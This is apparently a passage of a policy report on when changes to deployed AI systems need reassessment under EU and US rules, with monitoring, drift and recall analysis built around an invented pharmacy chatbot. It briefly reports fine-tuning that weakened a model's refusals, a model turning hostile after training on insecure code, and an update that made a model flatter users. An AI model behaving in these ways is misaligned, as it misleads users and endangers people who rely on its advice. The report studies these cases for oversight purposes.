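Requiring a new assessment after every change would be simple but would take a lot of time and money. If the chain revised its prompt every fortnight and pharmacists marked 3,000 answers each time, the marking alone would take 1,300 hours a year, most of one person's working time. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that bringing a system into line with the EU's AI Act can cost as much as €400,000. If each revision cost a tenth of that, the chain would pay about €1 million a year. It would probably stop revising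 the prompt, and an outdated leaflet might stay in use.

If the chain needed a new assessment only once a year, it could keep improving the chatbot. But with a new version every fortnight, by the end of the year the certificate would describe a version that customers had stopped using fifty weeks earlier. Legislators have therefore tried to define which changes require a new assessment, and they have chosen quite different tests.

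### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The AI Act's test applies to high-risk systems. These include AI for certain listed uses, such as recruitment, and AI in products that an outside body must assess under other EU safety laws. A chatbot that only repeats leaflets would probably not be high-risk. But it would be if the chain opened shops in Ireland and the chatbot recommended treatments to individual customers there in a way that made it a medical device needing outside assessment.

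Under Article 43(4) of the Act, a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment. A change is substantial under Article 3(23) only if it is made after the system has gone on the market or into use and the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial assessment. It must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy, data and human oversight, or alter the intended purpose that the assessment covered. A company that substantially modifies someone else's system becomes its provider and may also become liable for harm.

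The new assessment doesn't have to start from scratch. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European research centre on regulation, points out that the Commission's handbook on product rules lets a manufacturer keep its old tests and documents for aspects that the change doesn't affect. For a chatbot, though, someone has to show which aspects are unaffected.

The word "affects" causes most of the difficulty, because the Act doesn't specify how large an effect must be. CERRE imagines a retailer with software that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, and adds attendance records and video analysis, the modification is likely to be substantial. Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the software for every job it advertises, retrain it on the past year's applications,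 or lower the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page. Lowering the cut-off changes who gets an interview without altering any code or training data. The vendor might also replace the underlying model with a newer one.

A change can also be substantial even if the model stays the same. Ferrario and Hatherley's list of changes that matter under the Act includes new instructions for users, a redesigned screen and a different procedure for overriding the system. If the chain had its pharmacists stop checking the chatbot's riskier answers at six in the evening instead of ten, that might count, because human oversight is one of the requirements.

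A company can take on a provider's duties without changing a system, simply by using an ordinary one for a high-risk purpose. Hacker and Holweg think a personnel department does this if it uses ChatGPT to assess even a few job candidates, including when staff check the results by hand. CERRE is less certain about milder uses, such as summarising CVs that staff then rank themselves. A general assistant has usually had no initial conformity assessment, so it has no approved purpose to compare with the new use.

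The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, such as trying out a change on customers. Separate rules for testing high-risk systems this way require a testing plan, registration, official oversight and participants' informed consent. If the pharmacy tried a new version on 1% of its customers, it might need to follow these rules, because an authority could otherwise treat the trial as a release of the modified system.

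CERRE wants the Commission to publish criteria and worked examples, and guidelines were still in preparation in June 2026. It also wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, which would benefit Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, three of the members that supported or contributed to the series of papers. But CERRE also suggests a periodic check on whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification.

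Such a check could catch increases too small for any affordable test to detect one at a time. If each of the pharmacy's 26 yearly revisions added 0.1 dangerous answers per 1,000, the rate would rise from 1 to 3.6 per 1,000 within a year. CERRE notes that the check would add to companies' burden, but one comparison a year with the version originally assessed would cost far less than 26 new assessments.

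### Exemption until the design changes

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The later date would apply to the pharmacy's chatbot if it were a medical device.

Under the same regulation, a provider that lawfully put at least one unit of a "type and model" on the market before the relevant date can keep supplying more units without further certification, as long as the design stays the same. If the design changes significantly after that date, the provider must comply in full.

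The exemption is harder to apply to a hosted chatbot than to a dishwasher, because a chatbot doesn't come in units and it is unclear whether its design includes the system prompt or a model rented from another company. The exemption also gives providers a reason to launch before the deadline and then change as little as possible. A provider that finds a serious fault in 2029 could lose its exemption by redesigning the system to fix it.

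### Change control plans for American medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally expected an AI medical device to stay as it was when authorised. A manufacturer needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to the intended use. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again.

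In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for three parts in a plan. The description of modifications lists each change and states whether it will be automatic and whether it will reach every device or only certain sites. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will gather data, retrain the model, test the result against fixed criteria and deliver the update. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

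An invented entry for the pharmacy chatbot might let the chain replace a medicine's leaflet on the same day that a regulator lowers the maximum dose. Pharmacists would first have to mark 300 answers about that medicine, and the chain could release the change only if none gave the old dose or was dangerous in some other way. If the chatbot failed, it would have to send questions about the medicine to a pharmacist until the chain had fixed the problem. The marking would take five hours, compared with 50 for the full test, but 300 answers without a failure would only show that the failure rate for that medicine is below about 1 in 100.

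Plans solve part of the dilemma because the regulator examines the method of change instead of every result. They work best when the manufacturer knows what it will want to change. The pharmacy can predict that leaflets will go out of date, but it can't describe a model its supplier hasn't built yet. Plans are voluntary and were still uncommon among the more than 1,000 AI devices the FDA had authorised by the end of 2025.

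Before plans were available, few manufacturers reported retraining. Wu and colleagues traced 416 AI devices through 567 FDA authorisations up to July 2023. Manufacturers had updated 101 of the devices at least once but reported retraining the model on new data for only six. Only three of those reports gave any indication of how much data the manufacturer had used.

| Update reported | Devices |
|---|---|
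| New or additional task for the model | 55 |
| Software or hardware changes unrelated to the model or its use | 37 |
| Unspecified change to the model | 22 |
| New type of input, such as 3D scans | 21 |
| Different model design | 13 |
| Retraining on new data | 6 |
| New group of patients | 5 |

Some devices had more than one kind of update. Wu and colleagues conclude that manufacturers have a much stronger incentive to add features they can advertise than to improve the original model. The need for a new authorisation and the cost of collecting and labelling new data probably both discouraged retraining, and the study can't separate their effects. It also probably undercounts retraining, because some of the 22 unspecified changes may have involved it, and any change that a manufacturer thought too small for a new authorisation doesn't appear in the records.

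More retraining would not always have helped patients. The same researchers' collapsed-lung experiment showed that a model retrained for a new hospital can perform worse at the original one. A plan that allows retraining on one hospital's data should restrict the new version to that hospital unless tests elsewhere support a wider release.

### A third of the original computing

Companies that modify a general-purpose model need to know whether the change makes them the provider of a new model, even though most have no certificate that could lapse. Providers have duties under the AI Act on documentation, copyright and, for the most powerful models, safety testing. Under the indicative threshold in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

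The pharmacy's planned fine-tuning is a good test case. Training a model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text, about two to calculate the model's prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. With *N* weights and *D* tokens, the total is about 6*ND*.

Suppose the rented model has 70 billion weights and its provider trained it on 15 trillion tokens. If the 20,000 old conversations average 500 tokens, the chain has 10 million tokens to train on and uses each once.

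| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Threshold | One third of that | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Pharmacy's fine-tuning | 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The threshold is 500,000 times what the pharmacy chain would use. The chain would need 5 trillion tokens, or 10 billion conversations, to reach it. At 10,000 questions a day and one conversation per question, its chatbot would take more than 2,700 years to collect that many conversations.

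If a customer doesn't know how much computing the original model took and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a third of 10²³ operations instead for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Even the lower figure is about 8,000 times what the pharmacy would use.

The Commission, however, treats later training by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model flatter users, would therefore not have counted as a new model, no matter how much it changed the answers. The provider must still keep its documentation up to date.

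### Modified versions under American frontier laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 16 times as many as were used for the 70-billion-weight model above. The total includes operations the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A customer that fine-tunes such a model doesn't take on the developer's duties unless it uses that much computing itself.

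The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law sets no threshold for what counts as substantial, but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide. OpenAI published test results for the retrained GPT-5.6 models that it put into ChatGPT in August 2026, but a developer with a looser criterion might have treated similar versions as routine updates.

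New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 similarly rely on published frameworks and incident reports from very large developers, and don't require a certificate for each version. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could then ask why a developer had treated a particular version as a minor change, which would be a useful check on a decision otherwise left to the company.

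### Does computing track risk?

Evidence from fine-tuning suggests that the amount of computing used in training is a poor measure of how much a change alters a model's behaviour. Guo and colleagues weakened refusals by fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. If those examples averaged 500 tokens each, training the 70-billion-weight model on them would use 100 million times less computing than the threshold. GPT-4o became hostile after fine-tuning on only 6,000 examples of insecure code. Changes to prompts, filters and retrieved documents use no training computing, so they can never reach the threshold.

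A relative threshold also has the odd effect of giving customers the most freedom to modify the largest models. If one model took ten times as much computing to train as another, a customer could use ten times as much to modify it before becoming a provider. The largest models are likely to be the most capable, and so the most dangerous if the modification goes wrong.

The amount of computing still matters, because large amounts of further training can add new abilities, and the threshold would cover some of this training. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training on text, may have used 40% of the total computing for OpenAI's o1. If a company did the same share of training on another company's base model, it would use two thirds as much computing as the original training, which is twice the threshold.

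The threshold is also easy to apply and hard to dispute. If every small fine-tuning run made a customer the provider of a new model, a pharmacy chain would have to document the training of a model it knows almost nothing about. The Commission's rule is therefore a reasonable way to decide who should take on a model developer's duties, but it would be a very bad way to decide whether a fine-tuned model needs new safety tests. A customer 500,000 times below the threshold could easily conclude that its model doesn't need them.

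### Adding a check of consequences

Hacker and Holweg wrote their proposal while the Commission was still consulting on the compute threshold. They would keep it and add "consequence scanning", a structured review of how a change could harm each group of people it affects. They base the review on failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how serious, frequent and hard to detect they are. A customer would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or the review found a major new risk. They also consider presuming that every fine-tuning run is a substantial modification unless tests show that the model's risks have not grown. They think this would fit the AI Act's logic but burden customers too heavily.

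Under this test, the content of a change matters more than its size. Retrieving documents from an ordinary company archive would not make a customer a provider, but retrieving them from a nuclear regulator's files might. Fine-tuning on well-kept industrial data would usually be acceptable, but not on news reports about crimes, because the model might falsely accuse real people. A new system prompt would rarely make the customer a provider unless, for example, it told the model to produce hate speech.

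Some dangerous changes would still not count. Hacker and Holweg discuss a chatbot for factory maintenance staff that retrieves an outdated manual, causing a worker to be hurt. They would leave this case to liability law and the high-risk rules because the fault lies in the choice of documents, not the model. The case of the wrong leaflet at the pharmacy is similar.

The review would take far less work than marking 3,000 answers, but its result would depend heavily on the reviewer. One might regard the pharmacy's 20,000 conversations as sound professional advice, while another might worry about the private details and outdated doses in them. The company would do the review itself, and it would have an incentive not to find a major risk because that would give it the duties of a model provider. The review would also miss risks that nobody thought of, and few people would have predicted that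 training a model on insecure code could make it suggest murder.

Hacker and Holweg would also treat a change as insubstantial if it reduced several risks and increased only one, provided that the reduced risks mattered most for the system's purpose. An update that made a pharmacy chatbot better at advising on doses and interactions but worse at responding to suicidal customers might therefore count as insubstantial. Elsewhere they count a substantial increase in any relevant risk as a substantial modification, which is the better rule for medicines advice.

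The legal basis is uncertain too. The Act's article on modification deals with high-risk systems. Hacker and Holweg extend it to general-purpose models by analogy, but they accept that only the EU's Court of Justice could confirm this reading. They also want lighter duties for customers that modify models. A substantial modification would require a risk evaluation proportionate to the change, and a minor one would require only an internal review and documentation.

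A short compulsory test would improve the proposal. Even 30 requests that the chatbot should refuse would reveal a serious drop in refusals, whether or not the reviewer expected one.

### Can a provider foresee drift?

Under Article 43(4), a system that continues to learn in use does not need a new assessment for changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and documented. How specific the provider has to be is disputed.

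CERRE accepts that performance may change as a system learns from its users, as long as it stays within the limits set in the risk assessment. A provider that sets wide limits needs fewer new assessments later, but has to show at the start that the system would be safe anywhere within them.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) are stricter about agents, which may adapt as they build up memories. In *AI Agents under EU Law*, they conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. As of early 2026, the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance on such changes.

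The stricter view is more convincing when a plan sets no measurable limits. If "the chatbot may adapt to its users" were enough, any provider could avoid reassessment by including that sentence. A numerical limit is also useless unless the provider can check it. Suppose the pharmacy promises to stay below 1 dangerous answer in 1,000 but reviews only 300 answers a month. Even if it found no dangerous answers in a month, the true rate could still be nearly ten times the limit.

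A system's performance can also decline when nobody has changed it. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system scores surgical patients' risk, and another on the ward uses those scores to decide how readily to raise an alarm. The first system's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system is unchanged, but it now receives scores based on a different population and may miss patients who are getting worse, which makes the two systems less safe together.

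The definition of a substantial modification requires a change to the system, so it may not cover a pharmacy chatbot that does worse in winter because customers ask more about flu. Only monitoring during use would find such a decline.

### Will companies change prompts instead of weights?

If one way of altering a system triggers legal duties and another doesn't, companies may choose the second. Yew and colleagues call this "avoision", conduct that keeps to the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. In their example, seed producers responded to EU regulation of genetically modified crops by using radiation and chemicals to produce plants with similar qualities that the legal definition didn't cover. A company could likewise use a long system prompt to get behaviour it would otherwise have trained into the model.

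The compute threshold gives ordinary customers little reason to do this. The pharmacy could repeat its fine-tuning thousands of times and still use far less than a third of the computing that trained the original model, so it would gain nothing by using a prompt instead. The threshold is more likely to influence the few companies that do very large amounts of further training, which might stop just below a third or divide the work between several firms. The AI Office's consultation draft partly addressed this by adding the original and later computing together when checking whether a modified model had reached the level for systemic risk.

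The incentive to use prompts would be stronger under Hacker and Holweg's test, under which they usually count as minor changes. It could also be strong under the EU's exemption for older systems, if authorities decided that a prompt was not part of the design. The general test for high-risk systems is harder to avoid because it depends on the effect of a change rather than the technique. CERRE's list of changes that could affect compliance includes revised prompts that unlock new abilities.

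Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence of avoision in response to the AI Act so far, and the high-risk rules don't yet apply. Companies also have good reasons unrelated to the law to prefer editing a prompt, which is faster and cheaper than fine-tuning and leaves the weights alone. An authority would therefore find it hard to prove that a company had chosen a prompt to escape an assessment. It would do better to ask for a comparison of the chatbot's answers before and after the change, whatever technique the company used.

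### Five changes to the pharmacy chatbot

The table classifies five changes under the main tests, assuming that the chatbot is high-risk in the EU and a regulated medical device in the United States, and that its initial EU assessment covered only leaflet updates. The entries are judgements, since no authority has ruled on a case like this.

| Change | Substantial modification under the AI Act? | Possible under an American change control plan? | Over the compute threshold? | Provider of a new model under Hacker and Holweg's test? |
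|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised leaflet with a lower maximum dose | No, because the chain planned it | Yes, if the new answers pass | No | No |
| 80-word limit in the system prompt | Probably, because it made the answers less safe | Not in this form, because it would fail the plan's tests | No | Probably not |
| Fine-tuning on 20,000 old conversations | Probably | Yes, if the plan describes the data, training and tests | No | Depends on the review |
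| AI company replaces the rented model | Probably | Difficult, because the chain can't describe the new model in advance | Not the chain's modification | Not the chain's modification |
| Tool that sends repeat prescriptions to the dispensary | Yes, because it adds a function with new risks | Probably not, because it changes the intended use | No | Probably not, because the model stays the same |

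In the invented regression test, the version with the word limit failed at nearly twice the rate the chain allows. Without that test, the chain could have classed the edit as routine in good faith, because it looks trivial on paper.

None of the five changes comes near the compute threshold, not even adding the prescription tool, which may be the most dangerous. California's law would impose no duties on the chain for any of them. When the AI company replaces its model, it might have to publish a transparency report if the new model is large enough, but the report would not cover how that model answers customers when it uses the chain's prompt and leaflets.

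The model replacement is the hardest change for the chain to manage, because another company decides when it happens. The chain can't list the new model's properties in a plan, but it can list the tests that any replacement must pass and run them while the old version is still available. If an authority still required a new assessment, the chain would have most of the evidence ready, and its customers would not be using an unassessed chatbot in the meantime.

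## Monitoring a system after release and withdrawing it

The pharmacy chain's chatbot can get worse after the assessment even if nobody changes it. Suppose the chain pins the model and freezes the prompt and the leaflets, and the AI company keeps its promise not to alter the pinned version. A medicine's price could still double while the chatbot goes on recommending it as the cheap option. A weight-loss drug could pick up a nickname that was in none of the test questions. Customers who got good answers about hay fever could start asking about chemotherapy.

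A chatbot's performance can decline after release, as a dishwasher's does. A laboratory can run a dishwasher through a thousand cycles in advance to see how it wears out, but nobody can test a chatbot in advance on next year's customers.

Hospital systems have the same problem. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists changing populations and updates to diagnostic codes among the causes of declining performance. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) adds that clinicians can make drift worse by responding to a system's output. If a model flags a patient as at risk of a hospital stay and a nurse prevents it, the records will show a false alarm even though the model was useful.

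### Five years of a fixed algorithm

The largest study of drift examined an algorithm that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate which patients will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) applied the original formula to 27.8 million yearly records of 7.2 million veterans. The scores ran from December 2016 to December 2020, and the researchers compared each one with the patient's outcome by the following March.

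The algorithm flags roughly the highest-scoring 10% of veterans. Of those it flagged in 2016, 18.3% were hospitalized or died within 90 days, but by 2020 this had fallen to 14.3%. The higher false positive rate meant about 18,300 more veterans were wrongly flagged. There was no significant drift between 2016 and 2018.

The algorithm ranked patients almost as well in 2020 as in 2016. In both years it flagged about 48% of those who went on to have a hospital stay or die. But that group had shrunk from 3.8% of all veterans to 3.0%, while the algorithm still flagged a tenth of all veterans, so a larger share of its flags were false alarms. Its overall accuracy and AUC stayed stable, so anyone who monitored only those figures would have missed the problem.

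Kolla and colleagues link the decline mainly to the COVID-19 pandemic. But about two thirds of it had already appeared in the scores from December 2019, and only the last weeks of the 90-day window for those scores overlapped with the pandemic in the United States, so there was probably another cause.

The drift also undermined a measure of care quality, the share of high-risk veterans who had a palliative care visit. That share barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020, but the proportion of those visits that went to patients wrongly flagged as high-risk rose from 61% to 69%.

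Smaller studies show a similar pattern, where a model still ranks people well but its predicted risks become wrong. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* tested a model of severe tooth loss, frozen in 2016, on American survey data up to 2024. Its AUC fell only from 0.864 to 0.850, but by the end it predicted about 27% more cases than there were. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, based on a Polish intensive-care registry, calls this level drift, which statisticians can correct by re-estimating the baseline risk. In structural drift, the importance of each risk factor changes, so statisticians have to re-estimate the whole model. Recalibration would not have helped the veterans' algorithm much, because rescaling every score leaves the same people in the top tenth.

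Some models hold up well after release. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* followed a model that predicts deaths after surgery into live use and found only a modest decline in performance. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) cites research suggesting that over 90% of AI models can degrade over time, but that figure doesn't show how many degrade enough to matter. Finding out would take long studies, and *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of clinical prediction models, found few that followed a model beyond 12 months. A five-year study of a rented chatbot would be harder still, because the AI company would probably retire that version before the study ended.

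### What the chain can watch

| What the chain watches | When a problem could show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as topics and languages | The same day, if the change is sudden | Bad answers to familiar questions |
| Outputs, such as the share of questions referred to a pharmacist | The same day, if the change is sudden | Answers that stay the same after the medical advice has changed |
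| A sample of answers that pharmacists mark | Days or weeks | Rare errors, and facts the customer left out |
| Outcomes, such as a hospital visit | Weeks or months | Most customers, whom the chain never hears from again |
| Complaints | Hours to months | People who don't realise that the advice was bad |

Input monitoring can find faults that users would hardly notice. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare organisation, uses a model with 48 inputs to choose chronically ill patients for follow-up by nurses. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that the data were stable from January 2018 until a change of kit in March 2023, then gradually diverged over 18 months. Clalit's monitoring detected the change. An input can also shift harmlessly, so somebody has to investigate each alarm.

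Output monitoring means checking for changes in the distribution of a system's answers. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) proposes a separate software monitor for each hospital, because existing monitors usually pool data from all of them. A decline at one of twenty hospitals could easily go unnoticed in the pooled figures.

Outcomes are the best evidence, but they arrive late. The veterans' algorithm predicts events over 90 days, so nobody can fully check December's scores before March. Finding out what happened is also expensive if staff have to read medical records.

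User feedback arrives sooner but covers only some of a system's outputs. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital imaging system whose users rated 14.9% of its reports over 13 weeks, and 78% of the 638 ratings were positive. Since nobody rated the other 85%, the ratings alone are compatible with anything from 3% to 88% of all reports being unsatisfactory.

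*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides monitoring between the developer, which tracks drift and stability, and the organisation using the product, which tracks the safety of its users or its clinical work. The paper warns that holding data in separate organisations may limit this monitoring. For example, an AI company might see a change across thousands of customers' chatbots without knowing what a pharmacist should have said. A pharmacy chain using one of those chatbots would know the right answer but see only its own traffic.

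### An alarm for the pharmacy

Suppose the chain's pharmacists mark 200 randomly chosen answers a day, or 1,400 a week, which takes about 23 hours. At 1 dangerous answer in 1,000, they will find 1.4 a week on average. If the rate rises to 3 in 1,000, they will find 4.2. The weekly count varies by chance, and if its average is *λ*, the probability of finding exactly *k* dangerous answers is close to

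*e*^(−*λ*) × *λ*^*k* / *k*!

If the chain sets its alarm at five or more, it will get a false alarm in about 1.4% of weeks. If the rate triples, the alarm will go off in about 41% of weeks.

| Dangerous answers per 1,000 | Chance of an alarm each week | Average wait for an alarm | Dangerous answers given by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the limit) | 1.4% | 70 weeks | Not applicable (false alarm) |
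| 1.5 | 6% | 16 weeks | 1,700 |
| 3 | 41% | 2.4 weeks | 510 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 1 week | 700 |

At the tripled rate, the chatbot gives 210 dangerous answers a week. An alarm becomes more likely than not by the end of the second week, after 420 dangerous answers. To be 95% sure of an alarm, the chain would have to wait six weeks, by which time the chatbot would have given 1,260. The small rise in the second row is harder to detect, so a larger number of dangerous answers get through before an alarm than with the large rise in the last row.

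If the chain lowered the threshold to four, it would catch the tripled rate in 60% of weeks but have nearly three false alarms a year. It could also add up the counts for four weeks at a time and set an alarm at a total of 12. This alarm would catch the tripled rate 91% of the time and give a false alarm in 1.2% of four-week periods, compared with 5.6% for the weekly alarm at its original threshold. But it could not go off before the fourth week, so the chain should probably use it alongside the weekly one.

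None of this helps the customers whose answers the pharmacists mark, because those customers have already read the answers. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, multiplies three probabilities to estimate how much harm monitoring prevents. If *d* is the probability of detecting a failure, *t* that of then acting in time and *c* that of then containing it, monitoring prevents a share *dtc* of the harm, provided that the failures it catches are as harmful as the rest. For an answer that a pharmacist marks the next morning, *t* is close to zero. A filter that recognised 60% of dangerous replies and held them all back would prevent 60% of the harm straight away. The chain would still need the audit to discover that the filter had stopped working.

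### Safety cases and evidence that expires

In aviation and nuclear power, engineers often write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The pharmacy might argue that its chatbot's advice is safe enough because fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers are dangerous, and cite the 3,000 answers that pharmacists marked in March. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain that such arguments largely stay the same once engineers have validated a conventional design. The argument for an AI system may keep changing, partly because another company may control updates to the underlying model.

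They propose using software to update the case with new results from tests and monitoring. Authorities or accredited outsiders would check each version, and a registry would store the approved ones. If an audit alarm went off at the pharmacy, anyone reading the case could see that the claim about the failure rate was no longer supported, and which other claims relied on it.

Srivastava would also give each piece of evidence a review date and, where needed, an expiry date, much as deVadoss proposed for whole certificates. Where the evidence concerns the most serious risks, he would require daily checks of the monitoring data, a weekly human review and monthly tests of the safeguards, and would limit permission to operate to 90 days at most. His rules do not cover the effect of many tiny changes, and he advises each organisation to set its own limit for these.

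The pharmacy's daily audits could help renew such a permission. The pharmacists would grade 18,000 answers in 90 days. If they found ten or fewer dangerous ones, the chain could claim with 95% confidence that the rate of dangerous answers had been below 1 in 1,000. A chatbot with half that rate would pass about 70% of the time, so the chain would need a plan for when such a chatbot failed.

Permission can also lapse automatically. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal from the robotics company Wybe Labs, would suspend a robot's authorisation for a task if its performance fell below set limits. One kind of authorisation would require at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. A robot that needed one intervention in 400 hours would meet that limit, but its true rate could still be about 1.2 per 100 hours, nearly five times the limit.

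There is no evidence yet that any of these schemes reduces harm. Srivastava says nobody has validated his proposals, and Eide and Holt say the same of their thresholds. Lee and colleagues apply their method to a government system for evaluating tenders, which shows how to write such a case but not whether it prevents accidents. The veterans' algorithm gives a rough idea of what expiry dates might achieve. With yearly renewals from 2016, the first two reviews would have found nothing, and the third would have found a substantial decline. The expiry date would have forced that review, but the reviewers would also have had to look beyond the AUC, which had not changed.

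### Recalls and problem reports

Medical devices have the best public records of AI products going wrong. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, half within 458 days of authorisation. The most commonly reported problem was that people had not used the device as the manufacturer expected (12 devices), followed by faults in running the software (11) and unexpected output (10).

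Manufacturers recalled 2.6% of the devices that had a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. This seems to support testing on patients before release, but only weakly, because there were so few recalls. After adjusting for other differences between the devices, Ren and colleagues could not rule out that the studies had no effect.

Recalls also include many faults unrelated to AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared through 2023. Manufacturers recalled 40 of them, a total of 113 times. Three quarters of the recalls were for software issues, but these included scans that went to several patients. Other recalls were for a short battery life or a faulty lock.

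The FDA also collects reports of malfunctions and injuries. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room*, an investigation from February 2026, examined the reports about TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports in about the first three years of TruDi's use. After the maker added AI in 2021, the FDA received at least 100, which described at least ten injured patients. Two patients who had strokes are suing. The system's current owner says there is no credible evidence that the AI or the system caused any injury.

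The increase deserves investigation, but it doesn't prove that AI made the device more dangerous. Surgeons may have used it more often or become more willing to report problems. One incident can also lead to several reports. *From model failure to system harm* concludes that such reports can't give a reliable rate of harm. It cites one set of 266 reports, of which 16% described actual harm.

Gradual drift is even less likely to show up in these records. A doctor might report a device that pointed to the wrong part of a patient's skull, but hardly anyone would report that 14% of flagged veterans were hospitalized rather than 18%.

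### Duties to monitor and report

Manufacturers of medical devices in the United States must report certain problems to the FDA. The EU's AI Act will extend similar duties to other high-risk systems. Article 72 requires a provider to monitor its system according to a written plan, and Article 73 requires it to report serious incidents, including those its system led to only indirectly (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). The deadline for reporting is two to 15 days, depending on the incident, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

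It is unclear whether anyone has to comply with the rules on monitoring and incidents yet. The text of the 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postpones three sections of the Act's third chapter but not these rules, which are in a later chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore lists them as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. But the postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, so a provider could argue that no system will legally be high-risk until those rules apply, in December 2027 at the earliest.

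Companies also lack final guidance on reporting serious AI incidents. The European Commission asked for comments on a draft in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The final version was still missing after the July 2026 amendment, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027.

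Incident reports would only partly protect the pharmacy. If a customer ends up in hospital after taking a double dose, the chain must first hear about it and then connect it to the chatbot. Meanwhile, the chatbot could give 210 dangerous answers a week without a single report. Regulators should therefore also ask for the audit results.

### Recall, rollback and published weights

Once a company has found a serious fault, its options depend on who holds the product.

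| | Dishwasher recall | Rollback of a hosted model | Withdrawal of published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The maker and every owner | The company that runs the model | Everyone with a copy |
| Time needed | Weeks to years | Hours or days | No end date |
| What remains | Machines whose owners never respond | Bad advice already given | Copies and fine-tuned versions |
| What users lose | One machine, until its repair or replacement | The new version's improvements | Nothing, if they ignore the request |

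Hosted models are easier to roll back, as OpenAI showed when it quickly reversed its GPT-4o update. But a company can do this only if it has kept a working older version, along with the prompt and tools that suited it.

Rollback also helps only when a change to the system caused the problem. If the chatbot's answers are out of date because a regulator lowered a maximum dose, last year's version will be wrong too. The chain then has to correct the chatbot or switch it off, and the correction may require a new assessment.

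A developer that has published its model's weights can delete the official file, warn users, release a corrected version and ask hosting companies to stop offering the model, but it can't reach private copies. Under the 2026 amendment, the EU's AI Office can impose daily penalties on companies under its supervision that ignore an order to correct a fault. The penalties give a known company a strong reason to obey, but even a company that obeys can't retrieve a file from thousands of unknown computers. Testing before release therefore matters much more for published weights.

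### When switching off does harm

People come to depend on systems, so withdrawing them can cause harm. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers within days after many users complained, some of whom described losing a companion. Medical devices can also be hard to withdraw. A patient can't simply return a faulty heart monitor implanted under the skin, and a hospital ward that has relied on an alarm for years may no longer have enough nurses to work without it.

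Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot has reached 3 dangerous answers per 1,000 questions, or 30 a day. If the chain switches it off, its pharmacists can answer 4,000 of the 10,000 daily questions by telephone, giving dangerous advice once in 2,000 calls, or twice a day. The other 6,000 customers guess. If 1 guess in 100 is dangerous, that adds 60 a day, so switching off the chatbot raises the total from 30 to 62. Switching it off would be safer only if fewer than about 1 guess in 200 were dangerous. These figures are invented, and a real chain would know less about the rate of dangerous guesses than about the others.

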